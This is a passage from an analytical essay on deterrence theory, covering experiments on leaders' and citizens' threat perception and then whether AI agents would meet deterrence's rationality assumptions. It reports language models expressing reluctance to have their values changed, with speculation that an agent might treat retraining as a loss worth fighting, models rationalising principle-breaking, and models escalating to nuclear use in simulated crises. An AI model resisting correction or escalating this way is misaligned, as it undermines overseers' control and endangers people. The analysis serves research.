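The critics of the 1980s borrowed most of their psychology. Jervis took the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman, and Lebow took defensive avoidance from Janis and Mann, but neither had experiments in which people judged a military threat. Researchers have since run many such experiments. Students of international relations now mostly measure how people differ, as Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues explain in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* (2017), whereas early behavioural researchers looked for biases that everybody shares. Those early researchers compiled a long list of biases but could not say when each would appear or how strong it would be.

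Experiments avoid two problems that troubled the historians. Researchers choose at random which participants see a threat, so there is no selection effect in who faces one. They also know what information each participant had.

### Differences between people

Brian Rathbun, Kertzer and Mark Paradis treated rationality as something that varies from person to person. In their laboratory bargaining game, players who were more motivated to think carefully adapted better to how much power they had, even among those who cared only about their own gains. Achen and Snidal's assumption that leaders act as if they were rational may therefore fit some leaders much better than others.

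Threats also affect people differently. In Kertzer's experiments on a hypothetical military intervention, more patient participants were less sensitive to casualties. More risk-averse participants were more sensitive to casualties, but also to the damage withdrawal would do to their country's reputation. The same threat of a long and bloody war may deter an impatient challenger but fail against a patient one.

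Experiments by the political scientist Richard Herrmann confirmed something close to Jervis's claim that people fit new evidence to an existing image. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that his participants with stronger national attachments were more likely to see bad intentions in a country they disliked and good ones in a country they liked, even when both behaved in the same way. A country's bad record can be a rational reason to suspect it, but that record is the same for every observer, so it does not easily explain why the more attached participants were more suspicious.

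### Prospect theory and what counts as a loss

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, is the main alternative to expected utility as a description of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position but sometimes one they used to hold. Losses affect them more than gains of the same size, a pattern called loss aversion. People also tend to avoid risks when they expect to gain and accept them when they expect to lose.

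In a simple version, suppose that people feel a gain or loss as its square root, and that losses count double. The table shows the highest chance of resistance at which the base challenger, which gains 10 from success, will still attack under these assumptions.

| How the challenger judges outcomes | Resisted challenge costs 20 | Resisted challenge costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 33% | 20% |
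| Prospect theory, measured from its present position | 26% | 20% |
| Prospect theory, measured from a lost position worth 10 | 58% | 45% |

A challenger that accepts its present position is slightly more cautious than the rational challenger when resistance costs 20, and equally cautious when it costs 40. A challenger that still compares its position with what it had before its losses sees peace as a certain loss and war as a chance to avoid it. Raising the cost of resistance from 20 to 40 makes this challenger more cautious, but it will still run a greater risk than the rational challenger would at 20.

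Stein's explanation of the 1973 war can be restated in terms of prospect theory. Sadat still regarded the Sinai as Egyptian, so he was trying to recover a loss and accepted more risk than the Israelis expected. Berejikian (2002), in *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, rebuilt three standard deterrence games on prospect theory and derived causes of deterrence failure that conflict with the conventional view. But a theorist has to know the challenger's reference point, which governments rarely announce. Jervis had made the same complaint about values and beliefs in rational models.

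A historian could also explain the third row of the table by saying that the challenger finds the status quo very bad. Experiments can separate the two explanations by describing the same outcomes to some people as gains and to others as losses. When researchers gave a version of the disease problem to 155 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, their choices also depended on the wording.

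### How leaders read an opponent

Keren Yarhi-Milo studied threat perception in archives before she turned to experiments. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she compared how leaders and intelligence services judged an opponent's intentions in three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Intelligence services judged intentions mainly by the opponent's military forces, while leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, such as those Neville Chamberlain formed on meeting Hitler and Reagan on meeting Gorbachev.

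If this pattern is general, a defender that buys more tanks may convince the challenger's intelligence service but not its leader. Three cases are too few to show how general it is, but they suggest that the people behind "the challenger's estimate" in the arithmetic may look at different evidence and disagree.

The bargaining models imply that observers should believe a signal that a bluffer would find too costly to send. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested this in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), using 89 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and a sample of the Israeli public. Participants read about a dispute between states and judged whether one of the states would stand firm. The experiment varied whether that state had sent a costly signal, either by making a public threat or by mobilising troops. A public threat ties a leader's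 hands by risking audience costs, while mobilisation sinks costs because the money is spent whatever happens next.

Both kinds of signal made leaders and members of the public think the state was more resolved. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' case, in which leaders largely ignore threats. But how much the legislators believed the signals varied with their general attitudes to foreign policy, not with their military or political experience.

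That variation need not be bias. In the earlier example, nine in ten resolute defenders would call up reserves, but only three in ten bluffers would. An observer who first saw a 50 per cent chance that the defender was resolute should move to 75 per cent after the call-up, a rise of 25 points. One who began at 80 per cent should move to 92, a rise of only 12. Both have reasoned correctly, although one changed their estimate about twice as much as the other in response to the same signal.

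In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) tested which signs people use to judge a country's resolve. They ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of an imagined country to measure how much each one matters. Their American participants were "intuitive deterrence theorists" who paid attention to capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. They also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision-makers shared this view of democracies and interpreted costly signals in much the same way.

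The result about democracies raises a difficulty for a rationalist argument that democracies send more convincing threats because voters can punish a leader who backs down. Kertzer and Brutger found in 2016 that people penalised a leader for making a threat as well as for breaking it, so earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people cared about consistency. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* calls the wider evidence on the effectiveness of costly signals mixed.

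A leader must also predict what his own public will punish. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,852 American foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public in paired surveys from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In an accompanying experiment, they underestimated how much the approval of international organisations would sway the public. A president who overestimates the public's isolationism may expect little punishment for abandoning an ally, so a public threat would bind him less than the bargaining models assume.

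Elites close to power misperceived public opinion, and the researchers could measure the error because they knew what the public had answered. No one can check a leader's estimate of a foreign government's resolve so directly. The elites erred mainly because they relied on stereotypes of the public, not because they projected their own opinions onto it, so the error looks more like an unmotivated bias than wishful thinking.

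### Groups and hawkish biases

Leaders seldom decide alone, and Powell had warned that findings about individuals might not hold for governments. Hafner-Burton and colleagues saw some hope in this, since officials who collect information and argue with rival departments might produce a more rational policy than any of them would have chosen alone.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested whether groups correct three biases that may make war more likely:

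- **Reactive devaluation:** people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.
- **Intentionality bias:** people assume that somebody who caused harm meant to cause it.
- **Risk-seeking over losses:** people prefer a gamble to a certain loss, as prospect theory predicts.

In three large experiments, participants decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a hierarchy. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and neither group structure significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups did no better than uniform ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

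Discussion did not remove individuals' errors, which confirms an important part of Lebow's account. But the experiments did not reproduce bolstering as he described it. The groups were about as biased as their members would have been alone, whereas Lebow thought that officials in Berlin and elsewhere had made their leaders' errors worse. Unlike those officials, the volunteers would never meet again, and they had no careers to protect and little reason to tell a superior what he wanted to hear.

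In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the results to the war in Ukraine. He thought Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than expected, and that group discussion was unlikely to restrain him. The first point matches prospect theory's prediction for a leader who sees himself as losing. The second seems understated, because advisers in Putin's government have reason to fear disagreeing with him.

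In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer, Holmes and Mitsuru Mukaigawara report that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less after receiving new information. The smaller change could be partly arithmetic, because an observer who starts high has less room to move, as in the example of the two observers. The higher starting estimates are harder to reconcile with the 1980s case studies, in which governments about to attack usually underestimated their opponents. If cabinets behaved like these groups, they would be easier to deter than individuals, at least at first. But once a cabinet had decided that an opponent was weak, a costly signal might do little to change its mind.

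Records of real meetings show that the membership of a group also matters. Tyler Jost, Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub (2024) studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated the hawkishness of 1,134 officials. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. The advisers were not randomly assigned, so some presidents may have called in hawks because they were already leaning towards force.

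### Whether citizens can stand in for leaders

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. If leaders think differently, the results say little about whether threats deter them.

Kertzer (2022) compared how 162 experimental treatments affected political elites and ordinary people. The effects differed significantly in only 12 per cent of the comparisons, after he corrected for the number of tests. He also found that many of the gaps between elite and public opinion on foreign policy came from demographic differences, such as education, rather than from elites' special expertise.

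Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's main result survived many checks, but that few of the treatments had clearly affected anyone. If a treatment changes nobody's answer, leaders and citizens will appear similar even if they think differently.

| Treatments compared | Number | Share with a significant gap |
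|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's full set | 162 | 12% |
| After removing unsuitable treatments and pooling similar ones | 90 | 23% |
| Treatments that clearly affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Treatments that clearly affected elites | 30 | 63% |

Small elite samples make the results at both ends of the table harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher asks 50 officials a yes-or-no question, giving 25 of them one version and 25 another. Chance alone could easily make the answers differ by up to about 28 percentage points, so a study of this size would usually miss a true gap of 15 points between officials and citizens. The 12 per cent figure therefore probably understates how often the two groups differ.

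The figure of 63 per cent probably overstates the difference between officials and citizens. If a treatment shifts both groups by 10 points, an elite sample this small will show a clear effect only when chance has inflated it to 28 points or more. The officials will then seem to differ from the citizens even though they do not. The lists of wars had a version of the same selection problem. Guntermann and Lenz themselves think there are too few effective treatments for a firm conclusion.

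When elites differ from other citizens, they are sometimes less rational. The serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more likely than other citizens to persist with a failing course because of what they had already put into it. A challenger with that habit would be harder to deter after it had mobilised its army or announced a demand. The result supports the critics, who had been accused of treating statesmen like ordinary people.

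Reading a story on a screen may also not resemble facing a crisis. Brutger, Kertzer, Renshon, Dustin Tingley and Chagai Weiss (2023) varied how abstract several well-known experiments were. They found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical substantively changed the results, though adding more background detail weakened the effects. Leaders in a real crisis have far more detail than any questionnaire provides, so a bias that looks large in an experiment may be smaller in their decisions.

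The wording of an experiment cannot make participants afraid of losing a war. Renshon, Julia Lee and Tingley came a little closer to studying such emotion by measuring bodily signs of arousal. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that emotionally aroused participants made worse strategic choices in games where one side could not commit itself to a future bargain. They also warn that attempts to repeat well-known behavioural experiments have cast doubt on some of them, so a single striking result deserves caution.

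### The rationalist reply

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato reject the psychologists' standard of rationality. In *How States Think* (2023), they define a rational policy as one that rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from a deliberative process. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, consistent logic and substantial supporting evidence. For a state, deliberation means that its main policy-makers discuss the options openly and vigorously before someone with authority chooses one.

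Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that expected utility is the wrong standard because leaders in an uncertain world cannot know the probabilities it requires. Departing from it in an experiment is therefore not evidence of irrationality. By their own definition, most states are rational most of the time. They count Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 and Japan's in 1941 as rational, but not the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which they think rested on theories that were not credible and was made with too little debate.

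Mearsheimer and Rosato's position differs from Achen and Snidal's as much as from the psychologists'. It requires leaders to deliberate, which the "as if" defence does not, so minutes of confused cabinet meetings would be evidence against it.

Kertzer answered them in *How Political Psychologists Think*. He argued that when psychologists revise particular assumptions, they mistake this for a rejection of rationality in general. A psychologist who finds that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains can change that part of a model of choice without concluding that people are irrational. He also thought that defining rationality by credible theories has conceptual problems, and that the book's conclusions go beyond its evidence.

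The last objection has force because Mearsheimer and Rosato deliberately examined decisions that other scholars had called irrational. Finding reasoned debate in those cases shows that scholars sometimes used the label carelessly. But a few selected cases cannot show how often states are rational, just as the deterrence failures that Lebow and Stein studied could not show how often deterrence fails.

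Their definition is also too loose to show when threats work. One adviser may believe that firmness stops aggressors, and another that threats provoke frightened states. Both theories are credible under the definition, so a government could rationally act on either. That government could deliberate carefully and still underestimate its opponent, as individuals and groups do in the experiments.

In the forthcoming *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer question the link between deterrence and deliberation by the defender. They argue that standing firm and retaliating are intuitive responses, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They found support in a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, texts by American Cold War officials and a study of Reagan. If they are right, a hurried defender may be more likely than a calm one to carry out its threat.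 A challenger that understood this would find the threat more credible, but two states that were only afraid would also be more likely to enter a spiral.

### The missing test of need

None of these experiments tested Lebow and Stein's most distinctive claim, that a desperate leader comes to believe a risky attack will succeed. The experiments in which people gambled when faced with a loss measured their willingness to take risks, not whether they misjudged the odds. The three hawkish biases also do not include wishful thinking about an opponent's resolve.

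To test directly whether need changes beliefs, researchers could give all participants the same evidence about a defender and randomly assign some to a status quo that gets steadily worse. They would pay participants for accurate estimates of the chance that the defender would resist, and ask for these estimates both before and after participants committed to a decision. If participants with the worsening status quo gave lower estimates than the others, need would have changed their beliefs. If they gave the same estimates but attacked more often, they would resemble the rational challenger with a painful status quo.

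Researchers could only threaten participants with losing a small payment, whereas Lebow and Stein wrote about leaders who feared losing power or seeing their country collapse. Strong wishful thinking over a few dollars would be good evidence for their argument, but finding none would be weaker evidence against it, because people who can easily bear to lose have little need to deceive themselves.

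## Whether trained AI agents would meet the theory's assumptions

The psychologists' objections to deterrence theory are about people, who fear losing office, hate losses and tend to believe what they need to believe. An AI agent, a system that chooses actions towards a goal, might lack these weaknesses and behave more like the challenger in Ellsberg's arithmetic. This can be checked against the four assumptions that Lebow and Stein found in deterrence theory: that challengers are instrumentally rational, take risks to maximise gains, are free of domestic constraints, and know whether they are challenging or defending. Most AI agents tested so far run on large language models, which developers train first to predict the next word in vast amounts of human text and then to follow instructions.

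### The money pump

Some writers on AI expect advanced agents to meet the first assumption because inconsistent agents lose things they value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has its apple back but is three pennies poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

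The link to expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's choices maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** it prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not reverse its preference between them.
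- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The fruit trader exploits circular preferences, which violate transitivity. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses such arguments to suggest that people may reasonably treat a machine intelligence as if it had a coherent order of preferences, because any remaining circularity in its choices would be too hard for them to see.

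Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can violate the completeness axiom without losing anything. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. It might swap the egg and dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But it can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. A trader then can't exploit the agent this way, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

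If an agent of this kind could not rank seizing a province against keeping an alliance, threatening a slightly harsher penalty for the seizure might not change its choice. In Ellsberg's model, by contrast, every increase in the penalty lowers the highest risk of punishment the challenger will accept.

Training may also leave circular preferences in place. AI Impacts points out that an agent will fix them itself only if it can detect the circle, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, is moved by that loss, and can change its own preferences. Developers could fix them instead, if they noticed. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls it contentious whether agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, will come to maximise expected value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that full consistency takes more computation than any agent has, so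 an agent with limited resources may do better by following other rules.

An agent could be perfectly consistent without being strategic, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. An agent that lies on the ground and twitches maximises a function that gives the highest value to exactly that sequence of twitches. Zagare's definition of rationality had the same weakness. AI Impacts still thinks that more consistent agents would usually pursue goals more effectively, because they waste less effort undoing their own work. That seems reasonable for an agent that already has ordinary goals, but a defender could not infer from it what those goals are.

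### Tests of consistency

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between the two outcomes in each of many pairs, drawn from 500 imagined outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. Preference cycles like the one with the fruit were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they occurred in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice.

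Models tested in this format had to pick A or B. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises forced choices because they leave no way to say that two options are not comparable. The test could therefore miss the kind of gaps Thornley describes.

A harder test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often the seven versions passed this test in three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

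| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one. The test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. It is also lenient in one way, since a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time.

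A defender who relies on deterrence assumes that a worse threat deters at least as well as a milder one. An agent that violates this assumption might hold back when an attack would bring a trade embargo, but attack when it would bring both an embargo and a blockade.

The setting can also change what a model appears to value. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In a companion test of preferences between countries, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, was the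 least.

Suppose that a change of task altered how heavily an agent weighed losses against gains by a factor of 2.47. The base challenger's threshold would rise from 33 to 55 per cent if the loss counted for less, and fall to 17 per cent if it counted for more. A defender that had studied the agent in one setting could badly misjudge it in another.

### Whether preferences act as incentives

A threat works only if the prospect of an outcome changes what the target does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first confirmed that the models' stated preferences were consistent, as fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-back choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told each one that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either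 high or low.

Other models judged the work without information about the outcomes. They preferred the version written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the model to do well, the judges preferred that version 76.8 per cent of the time.

The models did worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful than when the prompt named no cause. Consequences therefore had some effect on their effort, but their own rankings of outcomes did not drive it. Writing better or worse prose is also quite different from choosing between peace and attack. Still, the results give reason to doubt that threatening what an AI agent says it values would deter it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites further work in which models' actual choices were only moderately coherent and their behaviour often departed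 from the values they reported.

Agents also make plain mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, a consistent tendency towards the same wrong answer, and variance, error that changes from one attempt to the next. The longer Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models reasoned or acted on a task, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones.

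This is compatible with the findings of Ajayi and colleagues, who compared models with reasoning on and off. Hägele and colleagues also found that allowing more reasoning reduced inconsistency somewhat. Their main result concerns questions on which a model happens to reason at length, and these tend to be difficult. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, which may make fewer errors on the same questions.

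Random error would be a particular problem for a defender that faced many copies of one agent. If each of 100 copies has a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is 63 per cent. This could happen even if the threat were credible and severe enough to deter the others.

### Risk, gain and delay

Lebow and Stein's second assumption is that challengers are risk-prone and seek to maximise gains. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare guaranteed outcomes with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. The same was true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election.

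That is evidence that an agent is consistent, but not that it likes risk. An agent that values $100 at 10 and $50 at 7 values the lottery at 5, so it takes a certain $50. It is cautious and still obeys the theory. If it valued $50 at 3, it would prefer the lottery and be risk-prone. A defender would need to know whether it faced a cautious or a risk-prone agent, and that depends on the agent's training.

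The stated preferences of larger models give some idea of what trained agents might seek. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which gives little sign of opportunism. They were also less willing to have their values changed in future. An agent that gave great weight to this might see its own retraining as an unbearable status quo and resemble the challenger driven by need that Lebow and Stein describe. This is speculation based on answers to hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show models actively resisting such changes.

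Models also share at least one human tendency relevant to threats. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum after a delay of up to five years, larger models discounted the future hyperbolically, meaning that the value they placed on a reward fell quickly over short delays and more slowly over longer ones. Human text is a likely source of this tendency, though the experiment does not establish that.

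Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its mind as an opportunity approaches. Suppose a consequence *t* months away counts for 1 / (1 + 0.1*t*) of its full value, and the harm from resistance comes six months after an attack. At a 40 per cent chance of resistance, the base challenger's expected gain is 6 and its expected loss is 8 before discounting.

| When it decides | Expected gain, discounted | Expected loss, discounted | Choice |
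|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the attack | 2.7 | 2.9 | Hold back |
| On the day | 6.0 | 5.0 | Attack |

The threat and the agent's values have not changed. A defender relying on the agent's plans from a year earlier would conclude that it had already deterred the attack.

### Reasoning that fits the reward

Lebow and Stein would ask whether an agent's needs could also distort its beliefs. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes the nearest counterpart to motivated bias. Researchers trained models on objectives that conflicted with written principles the models later received. The models gave plausible justifications for breaking the principles and played down the possible harm.

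This looks like bolstering, since the reasoning makes a choice seem better than it is. But a leader bolsters to relieve distress, and the experiment gives no reason to suppose that a model does. Training rewarded certain actions, and the model came to argue for them. The experiment also did not test how the model judged an opponent's resolve. Lebow and Stein's claim would apply only if an agent trained to win territory estimated a lower chance of resistance than an untrained agent that read the same reports. A stronger signal from the defender might then do little to deter the trained agent, for the same reason as with the wishful challenger in the earlier table.

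### The operators behind the agent

An AI agent has no voters or army to fear, but its operators write its instructions and can replace it, so it may not meet the third assumption, freedom from domestic constraint. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, even telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved its work. If an agent acts on its instructions and not on its own rankings of outcomes, its operators' goals matter more to a defender than its own.

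Threats could then fail in a new way. Suppose a government orders an agent to secure a port by Friday without saying what the government would give up to avoid a war. A neighbour's warning that would have stopped the government might reach only the agent, which has no instruction to treat war as a reason to stop. Domestic pressure can also still affect what the agent does, because operators who fear a coup can write instructions that reflect that fear.

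An agent might try to fill the gap by estimating what its operators would accept. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied this kind of estimate for ordinary purchases. A person who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. The models' judgments were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. An agent that estimated its government's values this way might value the port differently depending on how it framed the question.

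### Who is challenging whom

These experiments did not test the fourth assumption, that each side correctly identifies itself as challenger or defender, so whether agents would meet it has to be inferred. An agent learns about a dispute largely from its operators. If two governments each tell its agent that it is protecting a strait from the other's intrusions, each agent will treat the other side's patrols as a challenge. Better reasoning would not correct this if each agent's instructions left out the other government's account.

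An agent could run a copy of itself with the opponent's instructions to see how the dispute looks from the other side, which is hard for a cabinet to do. If both governments used the same model, this might predict the opponent well. But the agent would need to know those instructions, and a government has the same reasons to keep them secret as it has to hide its resolve.

### Why rational agents could still fight

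Even agents that met all four assumptions could go to war, because private information and commitment problems are not specific to humans. Zagare (2023) makes a similar point about perfect deterrence theory, in which the players are always rational but under some conditions still cannot avoid war. He thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union.

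Software might change this in another way, because one program can read another. Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing to a conditional choice. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts how Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea for computer programs in 2004. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's before it acts, and neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

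The following game shows how this works. The numbers are the payoffs to the side choosing the row.

| | Other side restrains itself | Other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 4 | 1 |

A state gets 1 more by arming, whatever the other side does, so two rational states both arm and get 1 each. If each instead submits the program "restrain if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise arm", both restrain and get 3 each. A side that submits any other program faces an armed opponent and gets at most 1.

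That program fails if the two programs differ by a single comma. Caspar Oesterheld's more robust program predicts the opponent's choice by running its code. To stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, each chooses restraint without running a simulation in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average. A state that always armed against this program would score 4 in 5 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15. It would do better to restrain itself.

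In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended the method to players with private information that they can credibly disclose. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), each program in their construction usually simulates all the others. It follows an agreed plan if the others do, and otherwise holds a deviating player to the worst payoff it can impose.

The earlier bargaining example, in which A did not know B's costs of war, shows why disclosure has to be conditional. A B with high costs would not reveal them unconditionally, because A would then demand 0.9. But A's program could commit it to demand only 0.8 from a B that proves its costs are high, 0.58 from a B that proves they are low, and 0.9 from a B that proves nothing.

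| | Without disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected share | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| B with high costs | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B with low costs | 0.40, by fighting | 0.42 |
| Chance of war | 40% | 0% |

Everyone gains, and B can safely tell the truth because A's code prevents it from exploiting the answer.

### What inspection could not settle

These proofs are about short programs in simple games. A language model's code is far less informative, since it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of intentions. An inspector would have to observe the model running, and Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that it could choose differently in a setting the inspector had not tried.

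Code also shows how an agent will act without showing what its country's army can do. Publishing a program would not have helped Japan in 1904 prove the quality of its troops or safely share its plan of attack. Disclosure solves the problem of private information only when the other side can verify the facts and revealing them does not destroy their value.

Agents can use readable commitments to make threats as well as promises. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might alter its own goals to bargain, promise and threaten more effectively, if others could partly observe those goals. In Chicken, an agent whose program never swerves will beat one that reads the program in time to swerve. If both sides install such programs before reading the other's, they get the worst outcome. In the arming game, two programs that always arm are in equilibrium, as peaceful ones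 can be, because neither side gains by restraining itself alone.

Quackenbush objects that a defender that still has a choice will concede once it has been attacked. A binding program would answer this objection, because its only instruction would be to fight. But a government that would rather concede at that point has good reason to keep a way of switching the program off, and a challenger that knows this will still doubt the threat. A declining state has the same difficulty trusting a rising rival's promise, because the rival could install a new agent next year.

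## Language models in simulated crises

Most of the experiments on AI agents described so far measured what models prefer when nobody is threatening them. In other experiments, language models play the leaders of rival states in a crisis, so researchers can see how the models respond to an opponent's threats.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional nations in war games. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and a few of their arms races ended in nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed when the scenario was altered.

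### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play a longer game. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states, Alpha and Beta, resembled the superpowers around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta had a much larger army.

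On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast each other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Payne scored the 30 available actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Nuclear signalling began at 125, and the first use of a nuclear weapon against a military target scored 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

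The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a lead of 5 points won the game. In 12 games the scenario also set a deadline, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The other nine games could run for 40 turns.

This design gives researchers a written record of a leader's forecast before each decision, which historians rarely have. It has no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have behaved differently under the same rules.

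### Why threats seldom worked

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The rate was lower after actual nuclear use, which Payne reports as 18 per cent in his main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in his appendix. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats, or 27 per cent, about the same rate as after nuclear-level actions.

The rules of the game explain much of these results, which makes them weaker evidence against deterrence theory than they seem. Suppose Alpha acts at 450 and Beta at 350. If Alpha repeats its move and Beta drops to 100, the gap grows from 100 points to 350, and Beta loses ground faster. Intense fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but a player that yielded had no assurance that its opponent would stop. In deterrence theory, a player avoids punishment by holding back. In this game holding back could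 bring punishment on, so a rational player would often have matched its opponent's escalation.

The 25 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because models raise and lower their actions for many reasons, and Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves. The games also could not show general deterrence, because each began during a crisis, with one side assigned the role of aggressor.

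No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give way. But his prompts gave them strong reasons not to concede. One scenario included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, and the scoring did not reward keeping the peace. The models also had no way to make the status quo more attractive to an opponent, the kind of inducement that George and Smoke accused deterrence theorists of neglecting.

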